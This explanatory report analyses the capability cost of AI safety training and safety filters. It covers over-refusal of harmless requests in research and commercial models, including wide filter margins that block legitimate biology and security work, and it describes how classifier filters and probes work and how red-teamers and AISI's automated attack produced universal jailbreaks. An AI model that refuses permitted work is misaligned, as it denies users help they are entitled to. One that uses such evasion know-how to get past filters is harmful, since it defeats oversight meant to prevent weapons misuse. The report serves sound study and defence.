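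The same people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. GPT-3 had learned to continue a text, so it might respond to a question with more questions, while InstructGPT was trained to do what the user wanted. Leike's method of converting the performance tax into compute would make the tax strongly negative here, because people liked the answers of a model more than a hundred times larger less. But most of the gain probably came from learning to follow instructions. Nearly every commercial model now has that training, so a developer can't count the gain again when it trains the model to refuse requests.

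### What reasoning models lost

The losses were much larger when Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, taught refusals to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They used three open models with about 32 billion parameters: s1.1-32B, LIMO32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 that they call DeepSeek32B. Other researchers had made all three by training the same ordinary model, Qwen-32B-instruct, to reason.

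Huang and colleagues trained each model for five passes over 1,000 examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal, which they built, follows each harmful question with a short, fixed passage of thinking and an immediate refusal. SafeChain, from another group, contains long reasoning about each request. To measure harm, Huang's group asked each model 1,000 new questions and had an automated judge count the harmful answers. They measured reasoning with two sets of mathematics problems, AIME24 and MATH500, and with GPQA, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions.

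Before safety training, s1.1-32B averaged 63.4 percent on the three reasoning tests and gave harmful answers to 60.4 percent of the harmful questions. SafeChain reduced the rate of harmful answers to 30.8 percent but also lowered average accuracy to 56.3 percent. DirectRefusal reduced the rate of harmful answers to 0.8 percent but lowered accuracy to 32.5 percent, below the 40.8 percent that the original Qwen model scored with no reasoning training.

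For the other two models, Huang and colleagues report reasoning scores only on GPQA. The table therefore uses GPQA for all three, and its last column shows the accuracy lost divided by the harm removed.

| Model and safety data | GPQA accuracy, before and after | Harmful answers, before and after | Accuracy points paid per point of harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal | 58.59 → 35.35 | 60.40 → 0.80 | 0.39 |
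| s1.1-32B, SafeChain | 58.59 → 51.52 | 60.40 → 30.80 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek32B, DirectRefusal | 55.56 → 40.40 | 50.70 → 6.30 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek32B, SafeChain | 55.56 → 54.55 | 50.70 → 42.10 | 0.12 |
| LIMO32B, DirectRefusal | 49.49 → 34.85 | 29.50 → 1.20 | 0.52 |
| LIMO32B, SafeChain | 49.49 → 41.41 | 29.50 → 30.50 | no harm removed |

Safety training with DirectRefusal lowered DeepSeek32B's accuracy from 55.56 to 40.40, a drop of 15.16 points, and its rate of harmful answers from 50.70 to 6.30, a drop of 44.40 points. The model therefore lost 0.34 points of accuracy for each point of reduction in harmful answers, or about one point for every three.

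The lowest value in the table, 0.12, is a poor tradeoff, because DeepSeek32B still answered 42 percent of the harmful questions harmfully after SafeChain training. Its one-point loss of accuracy is also too small to mean much, at two of GPQA's 198 questions. LIMO32B lost eight points of accuracy after SafeChain training and became no safer. SafeChain reported that its data made models safer and even improved some reasoning scores, but Huang and colleagues could not reproduce those results.

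A one-point drop in the harm score isn't always worth the same, either. One of the questions that Huang and colleagues treat as harmful asks for a Spanish swear word. After SafeChain training, s1.1-32B still answered it, but incorrectly. A developer would give up more accuracy to stop instructions for a nerve agent than to stop bad language, and a single harm score can't show which of the two the training prevented.

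Reasoning training had caused much of the harmful behavior that safety training then had to correct. The original Qwen model gave harmful answers to only 16.7 percent of the questions, compared with 60.4 percent for s1.1-32B. Training s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal took only ten minutes on eight high-end processors, and training it on SafeChain took about fifteen. In Leike's terms, the development tax was tiny, and almost all of the safety tax was lost performance.

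### Teaching refusals at a lower price

Two methods from 2026 greatly reduce this loss. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the training examples caused it. Safety datasets usually contain reasoning from another model or from people, and a model that learns to imitate it may drift away from its own way of solving problems. Their method, distribution-grounded refinement, asks the model to restate each example's reasoning and answer in its own words. A filter replaces a restatement with the original text if it is too long or comments on the task instead of doing it. Training then proceeds as usual.

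Xie and colleagues tested the method mainly on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B. The 7B model averaged 57.8 percent on four reasoning tests before safety training. Training on the original DirectRefusal examples cut that to 18.5 percent, a tax of 39.3 points, while training on the restated examples cut it to 48.7 percent, a tax of 9.1 points. With R1-ACT, another safety dataset, restating the examples lowered the tax from 36.7 points to 15.5, but with a third dataset, STAR-1, it lowered the tax by only 3.4 points. On s1.1-32B, restating DirectRefusal lowered the tax from 21.4 points to 8.3.

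Training on the restated examples preserved more capability partly because it made the models less safe. On a test of jailbreak attempts, the 7B model gave unsafe responses 1.2 percent of the time after training on the original DirectRefusal examples and 8.8 percent of the time after training on the restated ones. For the 32B model, the rate rose from 8.4 to 18 percent. If safety taxes are compared at the same level of safety, as Canale's rule requires, the method would look somewhat less impressive, though still much better than ordinary training for stopping plain harmful requests.

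The explanation has some experimental support. When Xie and colleagues increased the restated share of 600 training examples from none to all, accuracy rose from 29 to 66.4 percent. But restating may also have made DirectRefusal's short, fixed thinking longer or more varied, so the foreign style might not be the only cause. The most striking result came from a lighter form of training that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. With restated examples, the 7B model's average safety score rose from 38.3 to 98.7 percent, and its reasoning score rose slightly, from 57.8 to 59.2 percent. The original examples had no effect on safety under the same settings. If other researchers can repeat this on larger models, the tax on reasoning tests might largely disappear.

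Sun and colleagues change the training algorithm. Their method, SAVeR², starts with 100 worked examples that teach the model to assess a request before it responds. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for checking in its chain of thought whether the request is safe, keeping both the reasoning and the answer free of harmful content, making the two agree, and offering something useful alongside a refusal. The model trains on mathematics, programming and other ordinary tasks at the same time.

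At every step, the algorithm computes one change to the parameters that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If they conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that works against reasoning. Suppose the safety change would move the model three units in a direction that doesn't affect reasoning and one unit in a direction that worsens it. The algorithm keeps only the three units. This resembles the choice in Young's geometry to accept a little less safety to avoid losing capability.

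On a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1, SAVeR² raised the average safety score from 44 to 92.8 percent, while the average score on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8 percent. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a single reward for safety reached only 78.7 percent on safety and lowered capability by 3.8 points. Sun and colleagues also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Its share of safe answers rose from 94.6 to 98.8 percent, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 85.3 percent.

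Sun and colleagues overstate their result when they say that the method effectively eliminates the safety tax. The 7B model lost six points on one of the two programming tests, and small gains elsewhere hid this loss in the average. Their mathematical guarantee covers the main effect of each small step and puts a limit on the rest. It applies only to skills that appear in the reasoning data, so a model could lose its ability to translate poetry, for example, without the algorithm detecting any conflict.

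### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

A model can keep all of its mathematical skill after safety training and still refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a process. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* entry describes a test for such false refusals, with 450 items that pair harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts that are unsafe. The entry lists the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models.

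The newly trained research models did badly on XSTest. Xie and colleagues found that s1.1-7B answered every harmless XSTest prompt before safety training and only about half of them after training on DirectRefusal. Ten examples were enough to teach the model to refuse most harmful requests, but when all ten R1-ACT examples were harmful, it answered only 44 percent of the harmless XSTest prompts. With the full R1-ACT dataset of 959 examples, which teaches the model to judge whether a request is harmful before responding, it answered 81 percent. Most of the data goes towards teaching the model when not to refuse.

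SAVeR² shows that capability tests can miss a large rise in false refusals. The 7B model lost less than one point on capability tests, but its false refusal rate across three tests of harmless prompts rose from 4.7 percent before training to 47.7 percent after it. Adding harmless requests to the training data reduced that rate to 22.3 percent, while the safety score fell from 99 to 96 percent.

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) measures both harmful answers and false refusals. It pairs each of 500 harmful prompts about weapons, political violence and crime with a harmless twin. In one pair, about a famous robbery from 1950, the harmful prompt asks how the robbers could succeed against modern security, and the twin asks what happened. For each harmful prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about dangerous details that a response might contain, and three AI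 judges vote on each question. A response's score is the percentage of its questions that get a "yes", and the model's risk score is the average across responses. The false refusal score is the percentage of harmless twins that the model refuses.

The following results come from Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard, which adds private prompts to the published ones. Lower is better in both columns.

| Model | Risk score | False refusals (%) |
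|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 |
| o1 | 19.38 | 5.05 |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53.86 | 3.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 |

Knight and colleagues found that, across the 26 models they studied, those with lower risk scores tended to refuse more harmless prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, while DeepSeek-R1 had the fewest false refusals. The trade-off isn't fixed, though. Claude 4 Opus did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro on both measures, so some developers have taught their models to distinguish more accurately between harmful prompts and similar harmless ones.

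The value of one developer's safety training also depends on what other developers do. Knight and colleagues calculated that an attacker who sent each prompt to whichever model gave the most dangerous response would get a risk score of 89, higher than any single model's.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the test, shows that caution can easily be mistaken for safety. It put matching English and Korean prompts to 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The average risk score was about ten points lower in Korean. But the models also refused more harmless prompts in Korean, up to roughly double the English rate, so some of that apparent safety came with less help for Korean speakers making harmless requests.

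Caution explains only part of the difference. When the models did answer harmful Korean prompts, most of them gave fewer dangerous details than in English. Some of the attacks also worked less well after translation. When Lee and colleagues reduced the prompts to plain requests, the average gap between the languages shrank to less than one point.

### Do the leading models pay the same tax?

The experiments on open reasoning models show that careless safety training can ruin a model's reasoning, and that better methods avoid most of the damage. They are much weaker evidence about the leading commercial models. Huang and colleagues added safety as a separate last stage without mixing in reasoning tasks, which they call a simplified version of what developers do. They quote DeepSeek's description of R1, in which the final stage trained the model to be helpful and harmless while also refining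 its reasoning. SAVeR² suggests that such mixing matters. When Sun and colleagues left out the reasoning data, the 7B model scored about 2.5 points lower on MATH500 and 3.6 points lower on the harder programming test.

The three models in Huang and colleagues' study may also have been unusually fragile. All of them had learned to reason by imitating worked solutions, and DirectRefusal lowered each one's GPQA score to that of the original Qwen model or below, as though the refusal training had overwritten what they had learned. Skills learned through long reinforcement learning might be more durable. The full DeepSeek-R1's small loss on MMLU is consistent with this, but MMLU tests knowledge more than long reasoning, so it could easily miss the kind of damage that Huang and colleagues found.

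Commercial developers also want safety training to make models resist skilled attackers and behave well over hours of unsupervised work, not just refuse single questions. That could reduce capability more than any training in these studies did. The safety tax on a leading model could therefore be lower or higher than the published figures.

Measuring directly how much capability a leading model loses to safety training would require its scores before and after that training. Anthropic's system cards, the reports of test results that it publishes with its models, instead compare a new model with earlier ones. Suppose a new model would have scored 80 without safety training and scores 77 with it, while its predecessor scored 70. The comparison would show the gain of seven points but not the three points lost to safety training.

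The cards contain more data on refusals. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76 percent of prohibited requests, up from 97.27 percent for Opus 4, so the failure rate fell by more than half. According to Anthropic, Opus 5, from July 2026, kept a high rate of harmless responses and had one of the lowest false refusal rates of any recent model. On these tests, at least, Anthropic has avoided the wholesale refusals that appeared in the small research models.

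Other releases show a smaller trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests related to cyberattacks much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic found that it also refused harmless ones more often. Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, rarely refused harmless requests, but Anthropic reported that it gave undesirable responses to harmful ones somewhat more often than Mythos 5.

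A low rate of false refusals also doesn't guarantee good answers. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had very few, but Anthropic found that they handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. It largely fixed this by rewriting the standing instructions the models receive on claude.ai, which requires no further training.

Some of what users experience as overcautious training comes from classifiers around the model. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one model with different safeguards. The previous pair also shared parameters, but paddo (2026) notes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Safety training can't account for that gap, because both versions had received the same training.

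## Filters on requests and answers: price and resistance to attack

The filters around Fable 5.1 account for the gap. When one flags a cybersecurity request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, handles it instead. Anthropic says in *Made with Fable 5.1* that these substitutions probably lowered Fable's test scores.

Anthropic has published the computing requirements and refusal rates of successive versions of one filter, Constitutional Classifiers, along with the results of several thousand hours of attempts to break it. In less than a year, the filter came to need about 95 percent less computation and probably became harder to break.

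### From written rules to a filter

Anthropic begins with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not help with. For example, the rules permit a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. Claude then writes many harmless and harmful requests and answers that illustrate the rules. Anthropic varies them by translating them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.

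Anthropic trains one classifier to judge requests and another to judge answers. It includes harmless questions from a contractor in the training data so that the classifiers learn what not to flag. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without first collecting real conversations about it.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early prototype of the company's filters was very hard to break. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the challenge, and none succeeded. But the prototype was impractical because it refused too many harmless questions and needed a great deal of computing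 power.

Anthropic then built a lighter version of the classifiers and tested it on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, and added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance.

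The 4.4 percent was measured on single attempts from a fixed list, so it is a poor guide to how well the filter would resist people searching for a universal jailbreak. For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to look for one, using eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Four participants got past all eight questions, none before the sixth day, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

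The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to learn this. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered the filter. However, real attackers can take longer than a week.

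### Reading the answer together with the request

The 2025 version judged each answer without seeing the request, so it could miss answers that look harmless on their own but are dangerous in response to a particular question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It judges the request first, then checks the answer together with the request every few words as the model writes. If the exchange becomes harmful partway through, the classifier can stop it.

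This made the filter harder to break but increased the computation it needed by 50 percent, because a larger classifier now had to read the answers as well. Most of the extra computation was wasted, since nearly all of a commercial model's traffic is harmless.

### Why a cheap first stage cuts the bill

Cunningham and colleagues therefore split the work into a cascade of two classifiers. A small one that needs little computing checks everything and passes anything suspicious to a larger, more accurate one, which decides whether to block it. The small classifier can be set to flag content readily, because its false alarms only add some computing. Users notice nothing unless the larger classifier blocks the content.

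Suppose it costs 1 unit to run the larger classifier on one exchange. The small classifier costs about a third as much, and it passes on about 10 percent of the traffic. The average cost is then

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

which is less than half the cost of running the larger classifier on everything. The small classifier accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43 units, or 77 percent of the bill. A cheaper second stage would therefore save very little, and any further large saving has to come from the first.

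In practice, the whole system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier. A newer second-stage model and faster software cut the cost by a factor of three, so the cascade itself cut it by a factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the simple calculation suggests.

A cascade also has a weakness, because the larger classifier never checks attacks that the smaller one misses. If the first stage flags 98 percent of harmful exchanges and sends them to the second, which blocks 95 percent of those, the system blocks 93 percent overall. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first stage to flag the vast majority of attacks in their own test data, even though it then also flagged a lot of harmless traffic.

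### A detector inside the model

The next version replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. As a model writes, it calculates long lists of numbers at each of its layers, uses them to choose the next token (a word or part of a word), and then discards them. The probe reuses these numbers to estimate the chance that the exchange is harmful:

pₜ = σ(W · ψₜ + b)

Here ψₜ is the list of numbers from all the model's layers at token t, and W is a list of weights of the same length. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, sums the results and adds a constant, b. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the total into a probability. A total of −5 gives 0.7 percent, zero gives 50 percent, and 3 gives 95 percent. Training finds the values of W and b that best separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

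A probe takes very little computing because it uses numbers the model has already produced. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A probe that works while the model is still writing is hard to train for two reasons. First, a single odd word can produce a high total, so Cunningham and colleagues average the totals over 16 tokens during training and use a running average afterwards. Second, each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful answer may open with a harmless paragraph, so ordinary training would train the probe to flag such openings.

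They solve this by weighting each point in the text in proportion to eᶻ, where z is the averaged total at that point. A point with a total of 3 counts about 150 times as much as one with a total of −2, so the probe learns mainly from the passages it scores as most suspicious. Training also heavily penalizes the probe for confidently flagging a harmless text, because one false alarm is enough to cut off an answer.

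On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small commercial model. However, it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The two together did better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. Two ordinary classifiers of different sizes made more similar mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best mixture for each pair on the same data they used to test it, which may slightly inflate the results.

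In the final system, the probe reads everything and passes on about 5.5 percent of traffic. For those exchanges, the decision rests on a weighted average in which the probe counts for 55 percent and the Haiku classifier for 45 percent. With a first stage that costs almost nothing, the average cost is

0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

or about an eighth of the earlier 0.43, which matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing at roughly 1 percent for a model like Claude Opus 4. The company with the $1 million monthly bill would now pay about $10,000 for its filter instead of $237,000.

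### How many harmless requests it blocks

In December 2025, Anthropic tested the final system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month. It flagged 0.05 percent of requests, about a third less than the 0.073 percent refused by Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the old design. Anthropic reports a drop of 87 percent from the original filter, but calculates it from the 0.38 percentage points measured on a small sample in 2025. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the exchange classifier or the first cascade, so some of the saving in computing may have meant more refusals for users.

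Even at such a low rate, most of the blocked requests could be harmless. Suppose one request in 100,000 is an attempt to make a weapon, and the filter blocks 95 percent of those and 0.05 percent of everything else. Out of 10 million requests, it would block 95 dangerous ones and about 5,000 harmless ones. A developer therefore can't assume that everyone whose request is blocked has bad intent, and would need many hours of human review to find the few dangerous users.

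### How much harder it became to break

Testers tried to get each design to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single attack got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | Real traffic refused |
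|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 vulnerabilities in the old design were jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions, and testers needed an average of 27 hours to find one. The exchange classifier had one such jailbreak, which took 100 hours to find. Testers found no such jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of testing, and its single high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

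The second-to-last column makes the improvement look steadier than it was. At the old design's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none, so the final system's result is weak evidence by itself. The three newer designs together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate, and luck is a much less likely explanation for that difference. Reading the request and answer together probably made the filter stronger. It is unclear whether the probe strengthened it further, especially because the questions and rewards changed between rounds.

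Test results also depend on who does the testing. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two classifiers, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks of two companies' filters. The attack took about $330 and 660,000 queries for Anthropic's filter, and about $210 and 800,000 queries for the filter on requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.

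AISI ran its attack on Anthropic before the December trial, so the result doesn't apply directly to the final system. The prices also exclude the months of research behind the attack. The attack set off the filters a great many times, using accounts that were exempt from bans. An ordinary customer would probably have been banned long before the attack was complete. AISI doubts that better classifiers alone would solve the problem and recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests. Both companies have since developed countermeasures.

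When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it changed its terms so that it could keep business customers' traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly because some attacks can be detected only by searching across many requests. Some customers objected to the loss of privacy. By September, Anthropic was developing a system to store the data on customers' own infrastructure, and eligible customers could use Fable with no data retention until that system was ready.

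### Similar filters at Google and OpenAI

Google DeepMind reached much the same design for a different danger. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probe made fewer errors than a language model instructed to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Checking every conversation with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service.

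In Google's cascade, a very low probe score lets the request through, a very high score blocks it, and an uncertain score sends it to a larger model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the larger model, the cascade sent on about 8 percent of requests and made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. If the probe costs almost nothing, this cascade costs about a twelfth as much as sending every request to Flash. In another configuration, the cascade outperformed Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost.

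The probes were less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. Probes trained on short requests did badly on long ones, and training on long requests raised the training cost more than tenfold. Kramár and colleagues therefore redesigned the probe so that it could be trained on short texts and still work on long ones. This helped, and Google now uses probes in Gemini.

However, their methods did little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the filter. The two companies' results thus agree more on a filter's cost than on its resistance to attack. Google's figures show that a probe can sort a fixed collection of requests accurately and at low cost, but this is easier than stopping attackers who adapt. Because Google's probes read only requests, they also can't catch a conversation that becomes dangerous only in the answer.

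OpenAI's system, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, also uses two stages. A fast classifier decides whether a conversation concerns a sensitive subject such as biology, and a more expensive one examines the conversations that do. Recognizing the subject is easier than spotting a jailbreak, but even a biology student's homework would go to the second stage. Similarly, the probe in Anthropic's later filter for cyberattacks sends anything that appears related to cybersecurity to the next stage.

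### The safety margin

By 2026, computing had become a small part of the burden a filter imposes. Much of the rest comes from how strict the developer makes the filter. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin.

Suppose a filter gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and all dangerous requests score above 60. If the filter blocks everything above 60, a trick that lowers a request's score by 10 points will let some dangerous requests through. If it blocks everything above 40, the same trick leaves every dangerous request above 50, so the filter still blocks them all. Lowering the threshold requires no extra computation, but users whose harmless requests score between 40 and 60 lose the model's help.

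Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the model's cybersecurity margin as much larger than in any earlier launch. According to a list Anthropic also published, the filter was meant to block ransomware, which has almost no legitimate use, and penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its own systems and find the weak points. It was meant to allow debugging, installing security updates and investigating a break-in. Anthropic also blocked a large fraction of the tasks in between, such as scanning public systems or finding software flaws that other tools could already find, even though it considered them low-risk.

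Anthropic launched Fable 5 with an even stricter filter for biology, which blocked almost all questions on the subject, because it thought the model could give a malicious user substantial help that was unavailable elsewhere. The filter might therefore block a question about a blood test as well as one about a pathogen.

A fallback made such a wide margin easier to accept. When a filter blocked a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user received a notice. Anthropic reported that the safeguards took effect in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, counting the filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by collecting its answers.

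That figure counts flagged sessions, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.05 percent from the December trial, which counted requests. A session can contain many requests, and a single flag is enough for the whole session to count as flagged. If every session had 20 requests and the flags fell at random, a session rate of 5 percent would correspond to about 0.26 percent of requests, or about five times the December rate. But the flags were far from random. A novelist might never have seen one, while a biologist would have seen them constantly, so the average is a poor measure of how much the filter hindered the people it affected.

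Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that critics who objected to having to use Opus 5 percent of the time were making the wrong comparison. Fable was never available without the filters, so the alternative was to use Opus all of the time, and using it 5 percent of the time was a clear improvement. This argument helps a customer decide whether to use Fable, but it is less useful for measuring the safety tax, which requires comparing a system with an unsafe one that does the same work.

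Customers could also go to a competitor. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it said customers had given feedback on subjects including safeguards, price and data retention. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), developers may now have to address customers' concerns as well as release a more intelligent model. It is unclear whether Anthropic lost any business because of the wide margin.

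Anthropic chose such a wide margin mainly to save time. It estimates that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In Leike's terms, it accepted a higher performance tax in exchange for a lower time-to-deployment tax. In the month before the launch, it also moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards.

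### Narrowing the filters after launch

Anthropic made its cybersecurity filter stricter before later loosening it. Amazon researchers had found a way around the filter, which led to a US government order and the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the method in more than 99 percent of cases, but acknowledged that it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

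In biology, by contrast, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that retraining the filter reduced fallbacks by about 85 percent in testing. Over several weeks, Anthropic consulted experts inside and outside the company and rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in much more detail. It then generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Most of the original fallbacks therefore involved requests that Anthropic was willing to let through two months later.

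People with everyday health questions, students, and doctors and nurses doing clinical work gained most. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Better rules can correct a filter that wrongly flags a lab result as a weapon. They help less when the same experiment could be used to develop a vaccine or an attack, because the difference lies in who is asking.

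With Fable 5.1, in September 2026, Anthropic also loosened the cybersecurity filter. It told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session. Part of the expected reduction came from a more accurate classifier, and part from a rule change that allowed anyone to use the model to find flaws in a program's source code. The 60 percent figure therefore combines a technical improvement with a decision to accept a risk that Anthropic had previously avoided.

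The new rules still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form in which most software reaches its users. Attackers often have only the compiled version, while defenders usually have the source code, so the rules favor defenders without depending on a judgment about the user's intentions. They will sometimes block legitimate work, such as a company's check of a product whose supplier won't share the source code.

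According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model's filter produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than the filter for Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic kept Fable 5.1's filter more cautious than Opus 5's because Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks.

Outside testers found no sign that the looser rules had created a serious weakness. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to make Fable 5.1 attack known software flaws. It never got a complete, working attack from Fable alone, but in four sessions it got one by also using a less capable model, which supplied the critical steps. Another company, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan extracted useful information on two of 200 questions, neither among the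 100 that Gray Swan classed as harmful.

In tests with Anthropic's own automated attacker, Fable 5.1 was about as hard to break as Fable 5. But the 74-hour test was short compared with the 1,700 hours that testers spent on the weapons filter, whose only high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

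## Why some developers' safeguards hold and others fail

Anthropic strengthened its filters by repeatedly building, attacking and repairing them. If that work is what makes a model hard to break, a developer that skips it should end up with weak safeguards, however capable its model is. If robustness instead comes with capability, developers should get much of it from each new generation without extra work, and the safety tax should shrink by itself. The best evidence on which explanation is right comes from outside testers who have attacked several developers' models.

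### Ten minutes or seven hours

The UK's AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested, according to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

The effort needed to bypass safeguards varied widely between models. An AISI expert took 10 minutes to get past one leading model's protections against biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. Another model, released six months later, took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. The fortyfold difference comes from only two models, so it is better evidence of how much safeguards can differ than of how fast the industry improved. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent models.

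Protection can also be uneven within one model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI puts the time needed to jailbreak the model at about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Because this gap is within a single model, general capability can't explain it. Developers' effort might, since several have built extra filters specifically for biology. But AISI also points out that some kinds of misuse resemble fewer legitimate requests, which makes them easier to block without hurting ordinary customers.

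AISI thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money a company puts into developing and testing them. It also examined the main alternative explanation, that more capable models resist attacks better. Models' scores on GPQA, a science test, accounted for about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks from a public competition (R² = 0.097).

An R² of 0.097 means that a straight-line relationship with GPQA scores accounts for 9.7 percent of the variation in models' attack success rates. If someone guessed the average rate for every model and was typically wrong by 10 percentage points, using GPQA scores would reduce the typical error only to about 9.5 points, since 10 × √(1 − 0.097) ≈ 9.5.

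This is good evidence that capability alone doesn't make a model secure. It doesn't show that money explains the other 90 percent, which could also reflect training methods, luck or the particular attacks that AISI used. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* likewise found that better reasoning didn't necessarily bring better security.

### The same attacks on four models

The *AI Security Leaderboard* report describes a more direct comparison between developers, which FAR.AI made in July 2026. FAR.AI's staff collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. They combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for another 500. They then tried all 1,500 attacks on four models through the developers' ordinary APIs.

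The harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To limit costs, FAR.AI first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped any that worked on fewer than four. It tried the remaining attacks on another 24 requests, then tested those that worked on at least half of the 24 on the full set. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of a domain's 72 requests, or 75 percent.

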